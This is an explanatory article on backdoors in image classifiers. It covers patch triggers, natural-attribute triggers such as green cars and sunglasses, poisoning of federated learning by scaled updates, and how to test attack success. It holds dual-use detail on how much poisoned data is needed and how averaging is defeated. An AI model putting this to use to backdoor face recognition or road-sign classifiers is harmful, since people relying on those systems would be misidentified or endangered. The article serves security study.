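# Image classifier backdoors triggered by natural object attributes and rare image groups

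## How corrupted training data plants a backdoor

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "bird" or "stop sign". A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker has planted in the classifier. The classifier works normally on nearly all pictures, but when a certain feature (the trigger) appears, it returns a label the attacker chose. The trigger can be a mark that someone adds to the image, or something already in the scene, such as the colour of a car or a pair of sunglasses, in which case nobody has to alter the image. Attackers usually plant either kind of backdoor by corrupting the examples the classifier learns from.

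### Why a classifier fits wrong labels

Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks, which are formulas with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. The network takes in an image's pixels and outputs a probability for every possible label, and its answer is the label with the highest probability. To set the parameters, a developer gathers training images, attaches a label to each, and picks a loss function, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the attached label. Training searches for the parameters that minimize the total loss over all the training images. Finding them exactly is too hard in practice (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, *BadNets*, 2017), so developers approximate. They usually take a batch of images, work out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss on that batch, make those changes, and repeat this many thousands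 of times.

The total loss is computed the same way for true and false labels. In an invented example, 100 of 50,000 training images have false labels. Late in training, the network gives the attached label a probability of 99% on each clean image and 0.1% on each falsely labelled one. If the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, a common choice, each clean image adds about 0.01 to the total and each falsely labelled image about 6.9. The clean images together contribute roughly 500 and the falsely labelled ones roughly 690, so more than half of the loss that training could still remove comes from 0.2% of the images.

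A network can fit the corrupted labels if it has enough capacity to learn exceptions, and it generally does. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) replaced the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, with the same training settings that had worked for the true labels. They also fitted every mixture of true and random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) repeats the point that these networks have far more parameters than there are training images, and that the standard methods for discouraging overfitting do not usually prevent a very good fit to random labels.

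This is only memorisation, though. As the share of random labels approached 100%, the error on new images rose to 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes. For a backdoor to work on new images, the false labels must be consistent. If the mislabelled images share a feature that the other images lack, and all carry the same false label, the feature predicts that label perfectly. Learning one rule about the feature presumably lowers the loss more easily than memorising a hundred separate exceptions. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) offers a related explanation. The attacker draws the poisoned training images and the later test images from the same distribution, so a network that fits the poisoned images should also give the false label to the test images, just as it generalises from ordinary data. This is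 a reason to expect the attack to work, but it falls well short of proving that it will.

### The patch attack

The simplest backdoor uses a small patch as its trigger. Gu and colleagues demonstrated it in 2017 in a scenario where a customer pays an outside firm to train a network and then tests it on held-out images. The firm is the attacker and controls all of training, but the researchers inserted the backdoor mainly through the data.

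Their first target was a classifier of handwritten digits. They copied a random selection of the training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and changed the copy's label to the one they wanted. That corner is dark in every clean image, so the trigger never occurs by accident. They then trained the network on the original images and the altered copies together. At test time, the attacker brightens the same pixel in a new image of, for example, a 1, and the network classifies it as a 5.

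Gu and colleagues tested this attack on all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on clean data, and the backdoored network gave the false label to at least 99.91% of the images with the bright pixel. In a harder version, the pixel was meant to make the network raise every digit's label by one, and this worked on more than 99% of images. Some of the filters in that network's first layer, which detect small local patterns, appeared to respond specifically to the trigger. The attack succeeded when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set, and a larger share made the backdoor more reliable but caused more errors on clean images. In some runs the experimenters also had to change the step size or the batch size to get training to converge, which an attacker who can only add images to a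 dataset couldn't do.

They then used 8,612 photographs of American road signs, pasting in a yellow square, a bomb or a flower sticker about the size of a Post-it note. They labeled stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs and trained three networks, one for each sticker. Each network misread more than 90% of stop signs bearing its sticker, while average accuracy on clean signs stayed between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. In the network trained with the bomb sticker, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer who looked only at the average could easily have missed. They also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

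An attacker can plant a backdoor without controlling training. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the network or the rest of the data and can only add a few images. In their face recognition test, one party trained the model on the whole dataset of about 600,000 photographs. Around 50 poisoned photographs, less than 0.01% of the total, made the backdoor produce the false identity more than 90% of the time.

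All this work uses two measures, clean accuracy and attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of test images with the trigger that receive the attacker's chosen label, called the target label. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) writes these as Pr[f(x) = y] and Pr[f(T(x)) = y_target], where f is the model, x an image, y its true label and T the operation that adds the trigger. Neither number means much alone, since a model that labels every image "bird" has a perfect attack success rate for that label. If the test includes images from the target class, even an accurate model with no backdoor has an attack success rate above zero. With ten equally common classes, a perfectly accurate clean model scores 10%. Chen and colleagues add a useful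 third check by testing that a wrong trigger has no effect.

### What the attacker wants

Planting a backdoor is one of several aims an attacker can have in corrupting training data (data poisoning). NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, distinguishes these aims in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. An availability attack lowers the model's accuracy on all kinds of input until the model is unusable. Doing this with wrong labels alone may require mislabeling a large percentage of the training set, and the damage shows up in the ordinary performance figures.

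A targeted attack changes the model's answer on a few chosen inputs, often a single image, without affecting the rest. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on CIFAR-10 in centralized training, where one party trains one model on one pooled dataset. For each of 100 test images of planes, they tried to induce each of the nine wrong labels by poisoning 1% of the training data. The average success rate was 78.94%, but results varied widely: 58.67% of the cases succeeded in every trial and 17.44% in fewer than four trials out of ten. The poisoned images kept their correct labels and differed from the originals only by changes too slight for a person to see. Such attacks are called clean-label, while attacks that change the labels, as both 2017 papers did, are called dirty-label. According to NIST, clean-label backdoor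 attacks typically need more poisoned examples than dirty-label ones.

Unlike a targeted attack, a backdoor affects any image with the trigger, including images that nobody has taken yet, so the attacker does not have to know in advance which image the classifier should misread. The distinction is not always clear. In one of their attacks, Chen and colleagues used a single photograph of a face as the trigger. The backdoor was limited to slightly noisy versions of that photograph, and five poisoned examples were enough to plant it. An attack can also affect every image in some natural group. NIST classifies this as targeted poisoning, although it resembles a backdoor in several respects.

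### One dataset, or many participants

All the numbers so far come from one model trained on one pooled dataset. Much of the early evidence on natural triggers comes instead from federated learning, in which many participants (typically smartphones) train on their own data without sharing it. In each round, a server sends the current joint model to a random selection of participants. Each participant trains its copy and returns the difference between the trained copy and the original. The server then uses the average of these differences to update the joint model.

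Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the server's step as

new G = G + (η/n) × the sum of (Lᵢ − G),

where G is the joint model, Lᵢ the version that participant i trained, n the total number of participants and η a rate that the server sets. In their CIFAR-10 experiments n was 100 and η was 1, with ten participants drawn in each round. Every participant's change therefore reached the joint model at one hundredth of its original size. A participant whose own copy has learned a backdoor perfectly moves the joint model 1% of the way towards it. Nine honest participants are meanwhile moving it in other directions, and over the following rounds, in most of which the server does not draw the attacker, honest training wipes out what little got through.

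The attacker can get around this by scaling up the submitted change. Let X be the backdoored model the attacker wants everyone to have, which is still accurate on ordinary images. If the attacker submits G + 100(X − G) instead of X, the server's factor of one hundredth cancels the 100, and the joint model becomes X, apart from the honest changes, which roughly cancel each other once the joint model has nearly finished learning. An attacker who does not know n and η can raise the multiplier each round until the backdoor appears.

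This is model poisoning, in which the attacker submits corrupted parameters or updates. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts only the training examples, and software the attacker does not control does the training. Model poisoning was much more effective. One scaled update in one round brought the attack success rate to almost 100%, after which it declined gradually, whereas poisoned data alone achieved nothing in a single round. With repeated attempts, an attacker who controlled 1% of the participants and scaled the updates did as well as one who controlled 20% and only poisoned their data. Those backdoors responded to natural features, such as green paint on a car. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tried the patch attack of Gu and colleagues as data poisoning, and its success rate stayed at 10%, the floor for ten classes.

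Model poisoning can also happen outside federated learning. For instance, an attacker can tamper with the parameters of a finished model that other people download. The training firm in the patch experiments could also have set the parameters by hand.

Percentages from the federated and pooled settings are not interchangeable, because one counts participants and the other counts training examples, and the mechanisms also differ. The 20% figure mostly reflects how strongly averaging dilutes poisoned data, so it is not evidence that a pooled dataset needs 20% poison; Chen and colleagues succeeded with less than 0.01%. The 1% figure depends on a multiplier that someone who only contributes photographs to a dataset cannot apply. The attacker's data was also unusual. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, 20 of the 64 images in each of the attacker's training batches carried the backdoor,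 and no honest participant had any image with the same feature. The poison-to-group ratio, meaning poisoned examples divided by correctly labelled ones of the same kind, was therefore in effect infinite. In a pooled dataset, correctly labelled images of that kind would counteract the poisoned ones, but the model would train on the poisoned ones in every pass, with no averaging to dilute them. It is hard to tell from the federated results alone which effect would be stronger.

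### Triggers since 2017

The single bright pixel and the yellow square are now mostly of historical interest. Abbasi and colleagues sort current triggers into four families, which still include patches. Blended triggers spread a faint pattern over the whole image, and transformation triggers alter the whole image, for example with a slight geometric warp. Semantic triggers are meaningful things in the scene, such as an accessory, the colour of someone's clothes or an object in the background. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) describes much the same development and also includes triggers that change with each image. Researchers have studied semantic triggers less than the others, according to *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026).

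Gu and colleagues originally defined a trigger as any property P, with P(x) = 1 for images that have it and 0 for the rest, so a natural attribute can serve as a trigger just as an added patch can. An attacker who adds the patches knows the value of P for every image, but with a natural property somebody has to decide which images count. The categories of triggers are also still loosely defined. For example, the survey by Abbasi and colleagues lists the eyeglass frames that Chen and colleagues used under both patches and semantic triggers.

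## What makes a trigger a semantic attribute

Researchers use the word "semantic" for several different things, which causes part of the confusion. In 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues defined a semantic backdoor fairly precisely as one that makes a model give an output of the attacker's choice on unmodified digital inputs. A classifier with such a backdoor might label every purple car, or every car with a racing stripe, as a bird. The feature that triggers the backdoor was already in the scene when someone took the picture.

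Some of these features, such as a car's colour, occur without the attacker's help. Others, such as a special hat or pair of glasses that only the attacker owns, appear only when the attacker supplies them. The choice between them determines who can set off the backdoor. If the trigger is green paint, strangers will set it off without knowing and the attacker can't stop them, whereas only the attacker can set off a backdoor triggered by a one-off hat. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count both kinds as semantic because neither requires changing the image file.

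### Attribute, source class and target label

*Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) formalizes this idea. Let X be the set of task inputs, and let Bd be a yes-or-no test for the backdoor feature, like the property P of Gu and colleagues. The inputs with Bd(x) = 1 form a set X*. A backdoored model gives the correct label outside X* and the attacker's label inside it. The paper's own attack tampers with the training code, but the definition doesn't depend on that.

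A pixel-pattern backdoor uses a function to add the pattern to ordinary images, and the resulting images, X*, lie outside X, the domain of actual images. The feature that triggers a semantic backdoor is already present in some ordinary images, so X* lies inside X. The ordinary task and the planted rule then assign different labels to the same photographs, and no model can satisfy both. The patch attacker doesn't have this conflict. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov conclude that X* has to be a small part of X.

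For a classifier with a fixed list of labels, three ingredients are enough: an attribute test a(x), a source class s (the true class of the images under attack) and a target label t. The planted rule is then

f(x) = t if a(x) = 1 and the true class of x is s; otherwise f(x) = the true class of x.

In the best-known example, a(x) = 1 when the car is green, s is "car" and t is "bird". The attack success rate is measured only on images with a(x) = 1 and true class s. Let w be the group weight, the fraction of all images in this group. In an otherwise perfect classifier, a backdoor that always works lowers ordinary accuracy by exactly w. CIFAR-10 contains 30 green cars, and 30 out of 50,000 training images is 0.06%, a drop that nobody would notice in a performance report. An attacker who targeted every car would lower accuracy by ten percentage points.

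*Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about rare features. It describes an attacker who labels green cars as frogs in the training set and alters no image at any stage. The paper uses two kinds of semantic backdoor for each of six datasets, so the method is not limited to cars.

A trigger is probably not semantic just because it works on unmodified images. In *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), the attacker changes only the labels of the training images. The trigger is a high score on a linear function of the image, whose coefficients start out random, though in one version the attacker then tunes them. Some unedited photographs score high enough to set off the backdoor. But nobody could tell by looking at a photograph whether it has the trigger, so it seems odd to call this an attribute of the scene. A semantic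 attribute should be something that a person can name and recognise. Attributes defined this way have borderline cases, such as teal cars.

### Colour, marking, background and carried item

The examples in the literature fall into four rough kinds, which differ in what a network has to learn.

- **Object colour**, as in green or purple cars. The network has to tie the colour to the object, because a red car parked beside a hedge also contains plenty of green.
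- **Object marking**, as in a racing stripe. This is a local pattern in a more or less fixed place on the object, so it is the closest of the four to a patch.
- **Background**, as in a car in front of a wall with vertical stripes. Nothing about the car itself matters, and its owner can set off the backdoor by parking in the wrong place.
- **Carried item**, as in a hat or sunglasses. A person can put these on or take them off at will, which gives the attacker much more control. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, looked for objects of this sort in photographs that already exist, because the shortage of large datasets with real trigger objects holds this research back.

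Papers differ on whether items that people wear or carry count as semantic triggers. Bagdasaryan and colleagues count a special hat as one, whereas Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov put triggers that the attacker must bring into the scene in a separate category, physical backdoors. Most of the disagreement goes away if triggers are classified by who supplies the object. Ordinary sunglasses behave like a natural attribute because many people wear them anyway, unlike a unique hat, which the attacker would have to supply.

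Newer papers use "semantic" even more broadly. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), a study of federated learning, instructs an image-editing model in writing to add black sunglasses to an ordinary portrait. The model keeps the face, pose and background, so the result looks like a real photograph of the same person. In *FIDA* (2026), an attack on face recognition, the trigger is a small change to the eyebrows or make-up.

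A trigger can still count as semantic if the attacker edits the training images to add it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov let the attacker synthesise training examples with the feature, and rule out synthesis only at test time, when the attacker has no access to the input. However, real sunglasses must also set off the backdoor, and they might not, because an editing model may leave faint traces that a network could learn instead of the sunglasses. *FIDA* gives a plausible reason to expect real features to work, which is that cameras and compression tend to destroy fine patterns but preserve large features such as make-up. Confirming this would require testing on photographs of people who are really wearing the make-up.

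Some triggers combine a natural attribute with an added pattern. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) attacks segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image separately. One of its triggers requires both a specific pattern on an object and a specific colour of that object. Since the colour alone does not activate the backdoor and someone has to add the pattern, this is best understood as a patch backdoor that also requires a natural attribute.

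### The green-car experiment

The first evidence that such backdoors work on photographs came from federated learning on CIFAR-10. Bagdasaryan and colleagues chose green cars, cars with racing stripes, and cars in front of vertically striped walls because the dataset already contained some of each. The attacker wanted the joint model to classify all of them as birds.

| Attribute | Images in CIFAR-10 | Attacker's training images | Held out for testing |
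|---|---|---|---|
| Green car | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Racing stripe | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| Striped wall | 12 | 9 | 3 |

The experimenters divided the training images unevenly among the 100 participants, ten of whom trained in each round. The model was a small version of ResNet18, a standard image network, with 2.7 million parameters. An attacking participant had 640 ordinary images, like everyone else, plus the backdoor images from the table, labelled "bird". It added slight random noise to the backdoor images to help the model generalise. It also made six passes over its data, while honest participants made two, and took smaller steps, so that the backdoored model stayed close to the joint one.

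The experimenters gave every image with the attacked feature to the attacker, but they say the attack does not strictly need this. If honest participants hold images with similar features, the backdoor still works, but the joint model forgets it faster. In a study of handwritten characters, Sun (2019), *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, instead let honest participants hold correctly labelled examples of the attacked kind. This is more realistic for a common attribute and closer to what happens in a pooled dataset.

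In the single-round test, one scaled update raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without lowering accuracy on the ordinary task. Over the next 95 rounds the success rate declined unevenly, dropping soon after the attack and then rising again. Bagdasaryan and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to the attacker's small steps. By taking small steps, the attacker finds a backdoored model very close to the current joint model, but most other models nearby have no backdoor. Honest training therefore first moves the joint model away from the backdoored one, and later very likely moves it to a different model that also has the backdoor.

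The second test allowed repeated attempts and averaged the success rate over 100 rounds. In this test, 1% of the participants sending scaled updates matched 20% using poisoned data alone. In a group of 100, the server would draw the one participant sending scaled updates about ten times in 100 rounds, while the twenty using only poisoned data would supply an average of two of the ten updates in every round.

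The striped walls worked better than the green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that green cars lie closer to what honest participants have in their own data, so honest updates are more likely to overwrite that backdoor. This hypothesis is reasonable, because CIFAR-10 is full of cars in other colours and green things that are not cars, and both presumably push the model towards "car" or at least away from "bird". But vertical stripes across a tiny image make a strong, regular texture, which may be easy to learn whatever data the other participants have. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

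More surprisingly, the striped-wall backdoor worked better than the green-car one despite having the fewest images, nine against 27. Repetition during training may explain why. The attacker put 20 backdoor images in each batch of 64, whichever attribute it had chosen. If the 640 ordinary images made ten batches per pass, six passes included up to 1,200 backdoor images, counting repeats. Each green car then appeared up to about 44 times and each striped wall up to about 133 times. Someone who contributes nine photographs to a pooled dataset could get this kind of repetition only by submitting copies. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many distinct poisoned images centralized training would need.

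### What three held-out images can show

To measure success, the experimenters randomly rotated and cropped the three held-out images of each attribute to make 1,000 versions, then counted how many the model classified as birds. All the versions of one photograph show the same car in the same light, so a high score shows that the backdoor survives changes of framing. Only three photographs test whether it works on green cars in general.

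Suppose the three images are a random draw from all green cars and the backdoor works on all three. A backdoor that works on only 37% of green cars would pass this test one time in twenty, because 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 is about 0.05. One that works on half of them would pass one time in eight. To rule out a success rate below 90% with the same confidence, an experimenter needs the model to classify 29 out of 29 unseen green cars as birds, and CIFAR-10 contains only 30 green cars. Assuming a random draw is also generous, since all 30 come from one collection of small photographs and don't show whether the backdoor would work on, for instance, a dark green van at night.

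A model that misreads images with a particular attribute may only have memorised its training photographs. *Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (Mi, Sun and colleagues, 2022) lists semantic backdoors separately from attacks in which the model misreads only a fixed collection of images with falsified labels. An attack that only makes a model memorise 27 photographs belongs in the second category. Three new images, all misread, are evidence against pure memorisation unless they closely resemble the training photographs, but they are too few to show how far the learned rule extends.

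It is also hard to conclude much from the gap between striped walls and green cars. Each has only three test images, so one unusual photograph could account for a large part of the gap.

### Are semantic backdoors stronger than patches?

A semantic backdoor can't do everything a pixel-pattern backdoor can, although Bagdasaryan and colleagues call semantic backdoors "strictly more powerful." An attacker who wants a particular photograph of a ship classified as "bird" can add a pixel pattern to it, but a green-car backdoor is useless for this because it affects only green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that a pixel pattern works on any image.

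They are right that a semantic backdoor requires less access. In their example, an attacker wants self-driving cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. The attacker cannot change the digital images inside other people's cars, and fooling an unmodified model would require visibly altering hundreds of billboards. If the model has a backdoor that responds to the advertisement itself, every car running it makes the mistake without further action by the attacker. Access is the harder constraint for many attackers, so the semantic backdoor will often be more useful. The difference shrinks when the patch is a physical object. Gu and colleagues stuck a Post-it on a stop sign, which required access to the sign but not to the image file.

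Natural triggers also have drawbacks for the attacker. The attacker can't switch the backdoor off, and the owner of a green car may well notice that something is wrong and report it. The attacked group also has to be small, because errors on a large group would noticeably lower the model's ordinary accuracy. A patch trigger can work on images of every class without lowering that accuracy, since ordinary images don't contain the patch.

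Bagdasaryan and colleagues also used scaled updates to plant a pixel-pattern backdoor in the joint model, putting five patched images in each batch of 64. In one respect this was harder than planting the green-car backdoor, because the attacker needed 20,000 ordinary images for training instead of 640. With fewer, the model overfitted and classified most inputs as birds.

A third useful comparison is with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters at test time to make an untampered model misclassify them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that pixel-pattern backdoors are strictly weaker than adversarial examples, because the backdoor attacker has to corrupt the training and also alter the input, while the adversarial attacker gets the same result by altering the input alone. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov extend the argument to universal perturbations, which are single alterations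 that work on nearly any image. But they also note that a backdoor trigger can be as small as one pixel, which is smaller than known universal perturbations, so "strictly" is too strong here as well. In practice, the adversarial attacker also has to study the model to find a weakness, while the backdoor attacker chooses the feature in advance and trains it in.

Unlike adversarial attacks, semantic backdoors don't need anyone to change anything at test time. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov thought earlier researchers had mostly overlooked this advantage. They knew of only two exceptions, the 2018 federated learning experiments and a concurrent attack on subpopulations.

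### A definition from outside the task

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, January 2026) defines the term differently. The poisoned dataset is the clean dataset D plus a set B of extra images, all with the target label t. The attacker can draw B from any distribution, preferably one with little or no overlap with the original task, because overlap would reduce performance on D. The definition requires no source class or attribute test, and the attacker widens class t to include images unrelated to it.

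The experiments in that paper follow the definition closely, in centralized training. To poison a CIFAR-10 model, the experimenters picked a random class and added to it all the images of a random category from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different subjects. In one model, for example, they added fruit and vegetables to the class "horse". Such a category has 2,500 training images, nearly 5% of the enlarged dataset. The models averaged 94% accuracy on ordinary images. The poisoned models gave the target label to 90% of new backdoor images, while clean models did so no more often than chance.

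The paper cites green cars as an example of a semantic backdoor, although CIFAR-10 contains 30 of them with the correct label. Three images show where the two definitions differ.

| Image given to a CIFAR-10 classifier | Unmodified-input definition (2018) | Out-of-distribution definition (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| A green car | Covered | Doubtful: the task already includes green cars |
| A purple car | Covered | Unclear: perhaps absent from the data, but still a car |
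| A landmark with no car, animal or other listed object | Covered by the wording | The standard case |

A green car has a correct label, so classifying it as a bird is an error, and in a pooled dataset the correctly labelled green cars would conflict with the poisoned ones. An image of the landmark alone has no correct label among the available classes, so "bird" is no more wrong than "truck", and no training image conflicts with the attacker's label. The landmark hardly qualifies under Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's formal definition, because it lies outside X, the set of inputs that the task is about. If the landmark stands behind a car, however, it becomes a background attribute like the striped wall, and "car" is the correct label.

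Whether a purple car falls outside the distribution depends on whether the distribution means the images collected or everything the label "car" is supposed to cover. Bagdasaryan and colleagues are inconsistent about this, using car colour as their example of a naturally occurring feature but later listing an unusual car colour among the features that don't occur in nature. Though a purple-car trigger would have very few victims, it may be the best of the three for an attacker, because a clean model would probably classify purple cars correctly and few or no training images would counteract the backdoor.

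The two definitions also suggest different attackers. The 2026 paper considers the model's creator the likely attacker, since outsiders would struggle to plant such a backdoor just by publishing poisoned material when the backdoor images are unrelated to the task. This makes sense for vegetables in a collection of horses, but it is less convincing for green cars, which belong in a dataset of vehicles and animals and need only the wrong label.

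A *semantic-attribute backdoor* is a planted rule that gives an attacker-chosen label to images showing a natural attribute, with no pattern added to the image file. Green cars, purple cars and cars in front of a landmark can all be triggers. A landmark alone has no source class, and neither does fruit in the class "horse". Both are better described as unrelated categories that someone has attached to a label.

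### Testing whether the rule is about green cars

A high attack success rate on green cars is compatible with several rules. The network may have learned to classify green cars as birds, as the attacker intended, to classify anything green as a bird, or to be slightly more likely to classify any car as a bird. To distinguish these rules, an experimenter needs to test the model on green cars that were not in its training data, cars in other colours, and green things that are not cars.

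| Rule the network has learned | Unseen green cars | Other cars | Green things that are not cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green cars are birds | Bird | Car | Correct label |
| Anything green is a bird | Bird | Car | Bird |
| Cars in general lean towards bird | Often bird | Sometimes bird | Correct label |
| Only the poisoned photographs are birds | Car | Car | Correct label |

One can measure false positives for this kind of backdoor by leaving out the images of birds and counting how many of the remaining images the model labels as birds, although Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe false positives as not well defined here because the model correctly gives many images that label. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this count. Cars make up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so if the model labeled one in ten ordinary cars as a bird, accuracy would fall by only one percentage point.

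The choice of target label affects the test. If the attacker labels green cars as frogs, even a clean model might call a few green cars frogs, because many frogs are green. The experimenter should therefore run the same images through a clean model of the same design and report the difference between the two models' results. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* likewise notes that some natural images from outside the task act as unintended backdoors.

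The same paper gives a reason to add unfamiliar images to the test. In many of its poisoned models, the poisoned class responded to out-of-distribution images in general, including images from categories the attacker had never used. A model trained to label fruit as "horse" had often learned something closer to labeling any unfamiliar image as "horse". Neither clean accuracy nor attack success rate would reveal this. Green cars are much closer to a CIFAR-10 model's training data than fruit is, so the problem may be milder there, but a purple-car backdoor could easily have it.

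The most informative controls are inputs that almost match the trigger. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) uses such controls for models that generate pictures from written prompts. Its full trigger is a cat chasing a butterfly in a yard. The test prompts leave out the cat, the action or the butterfly, or replace one with something similar, such as a dog for the cat. For a green car, the equivalents would be a green truck, a blue-green car and a red car in front of a green hedge. The last would test whether the network requires the green to be on the car.

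Control images are easy to find, since the CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 cars. If the classifier labels none of 300 ordinary cars as birds, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Unseen green cars are scarcer. An experimenter can photograph more of them or digitally recolour images of other cars, but recoloured cars test something slightly different. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* faces a similar problem and reports two attack success rates, a "natural" one for images that already contain the trigger and a "manual" one for images altered to include it.

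## Accessories as triggers

An attacker whose trigger is an accessory can choose when to wear it and can lend it to someone else. Most of the research concerns face recognition, where each label is a person. Chen and colleagues imagine a building whose cameras recognise employees, and an attacker who wants to pass for an employee with access to most of the rooms. A backdoor like this has no single source class, because it should work for anyone who wears the accessory.

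The attacker can't control what other people wear, though. Suppose 1,000 employees pass the cameras every day and 20 of them happen to wear something that triggers the backdoor. The system then misidentifies all 20 as the same privileged employee every day, and somebody will probably investigate.

### Real glasses in face recognition

Chen and colleagues tested glasses as triggers in centralized training. Their dataset contained about 600,000 images of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos. That total includes images they later set aside for testing and for making poisoned examples, so the training set was somewhat smaller than the 600,000 reported in their introduction. In each training pass, they balanced the classes by drawing 90 images per person, or 115,470 in all.

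Chen and colleagues began with pictures of glasses from the internet, which they pasted onto faces. With medium-sized glasses, 57 poisoned images were enough for an attack success rate of around 90%. In a stealthier version, they blended the glasses into the training images at 20% opacity, so that a person checking the data would hardly notice them, and used full opacity at test time. Purple sunglasses still worked more than 90% of the time with 57 images. Large black-framed reading glasses worked only 7.25% of the time and needed about ten times as many poisoned images to match the sunglasses. Chen and colleagues suggest that sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

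The experimenters bought two ordinary pairs of glasses for the physical test, black sunglasses and red-framed reading glasses. They photographed five friends in each pair from five angles, which gave 50 photographs. To test one friend, they put the 20 photographs of the other four wearing the same glasses into the training set under the target label. They then added up to 180 faces from the dataset with a faint picture of those glasses blended in. They tested the network on the fifth friend's photographs, so the wearer's face had not appeared in its training data.

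The sunglasses had a 100% success rate for two of the five friends with 40 poisoned images, 20 of them real photographs and 20 edited. For the other three, the rate stayed below 100% even with 200. The reading glasses worked less well, although the success rate was at least 20% for every friend with 80 poisoned images. There were only five test photographs per person, so 20% means that one angle worked, which may be enough at a door where the attacker can try again. The small test also makes the 100% figures weaker evidence of a reliable backdoor. If the five photographs were independent, a backdoor that works on only 55% of a person's photographs would still score 100% about one time in twenty.

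The attack succeeded more often, and with fewer poisoned images, when the glasses in the edited training images were fully opaque. Even then, its success rate for one friend in reading glasses was only 40% with 200 poisoned images. The experimenters also retrained only the last layer of a second network, which others had trained on clean faces. In that network, the 20 real photographs alone gave a 100% success rate for another friend in reading glasses, for whom 200 images had not been enough in the first network. Results varied so much between wearers and networks that 40 images is best read as a favourable case.

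### Seven objects and ten volunteers

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, ran a larger study, also with centralized training. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, 535 without any trigger and 2,670 with one of seven objects. They started from three networks trained to recognise faces, replaced the last layer of each and retrained only the last two layers. The table gives the attack success rate when poisoned photographs made up 25% of the training set, averaged over all ten choices of target label.

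| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

Six of the seven objects worked well as triggers. With those six, accuracy on clean photographs stayed at 98% or higher in VGG16, but it fell to about 90% with some of them in the other two networks. Wenger and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs to poison 15–25% of the training data. This is a much larger share than Chen and colleagues used, but the training set had only about 430 clean photographs, so a 25% poisoning rate meant adding roughly 140 images.

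The tests also differed in difficulty. Wenger and colleagues divided the photographs at random between training and testing, so the poisoned data could include other photographs of the same ten volunteers wearing the object. Chen and colleagues tested on a new face each time. This difference probably explains some of the gap between the two studies' results.

Wenger and colleagues also tested an attacker with less control. They mixed the volunteers' photographs with those of 65 public figures and chose one public figure as the target. The attacker could contribute photographs only of the volunteers, a quarter of which were poisoned. Sunglasses still worked 100% of the time, the bandana 98% and the tattoos 97% and 99%, but the dots fell to 85% and the tape to 68%. With up to 500 people in the dataset, sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95%. The bandana also worked on 95% of faces from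 phone videos that the experimenters filmed in a new place.

Physical triggers also had some success outside face recognition. When a yellow smiley sticker was the trigger on nine kinds of everyday object, such as mugs and backpacks, the attack success rate levelled off at around 90% once about a tenth of the training images were poisoned.

### Why the earrings failed

Poisoning more of the training data did little to make earrings an effective trigger. When 40% of the data was poisoned, VGG16 gave the target label to 80% of photographs with earrings, but its accuracy on clean photographs fell to 75%. Size is unlikely to explain the earrings' poor performance, because the two tattoos were about the same size and worked well.

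Wenger and colleagues attribute the failure to the earrings' position. Maps of the image regions that most affected the network's output showed that it relied on the face, even in photographs with earrings. They then digitally moved the earring to the middle of the face and retrained VGG16. The attack success rate rose from 69% to 99%, and accuracy on clean photographs rose from 91% to 100%. Moving the other accessories down to the neck lowered the attack success rate, from 98% to 72% for the bandana and from 99% to 81% for the sunglasses.

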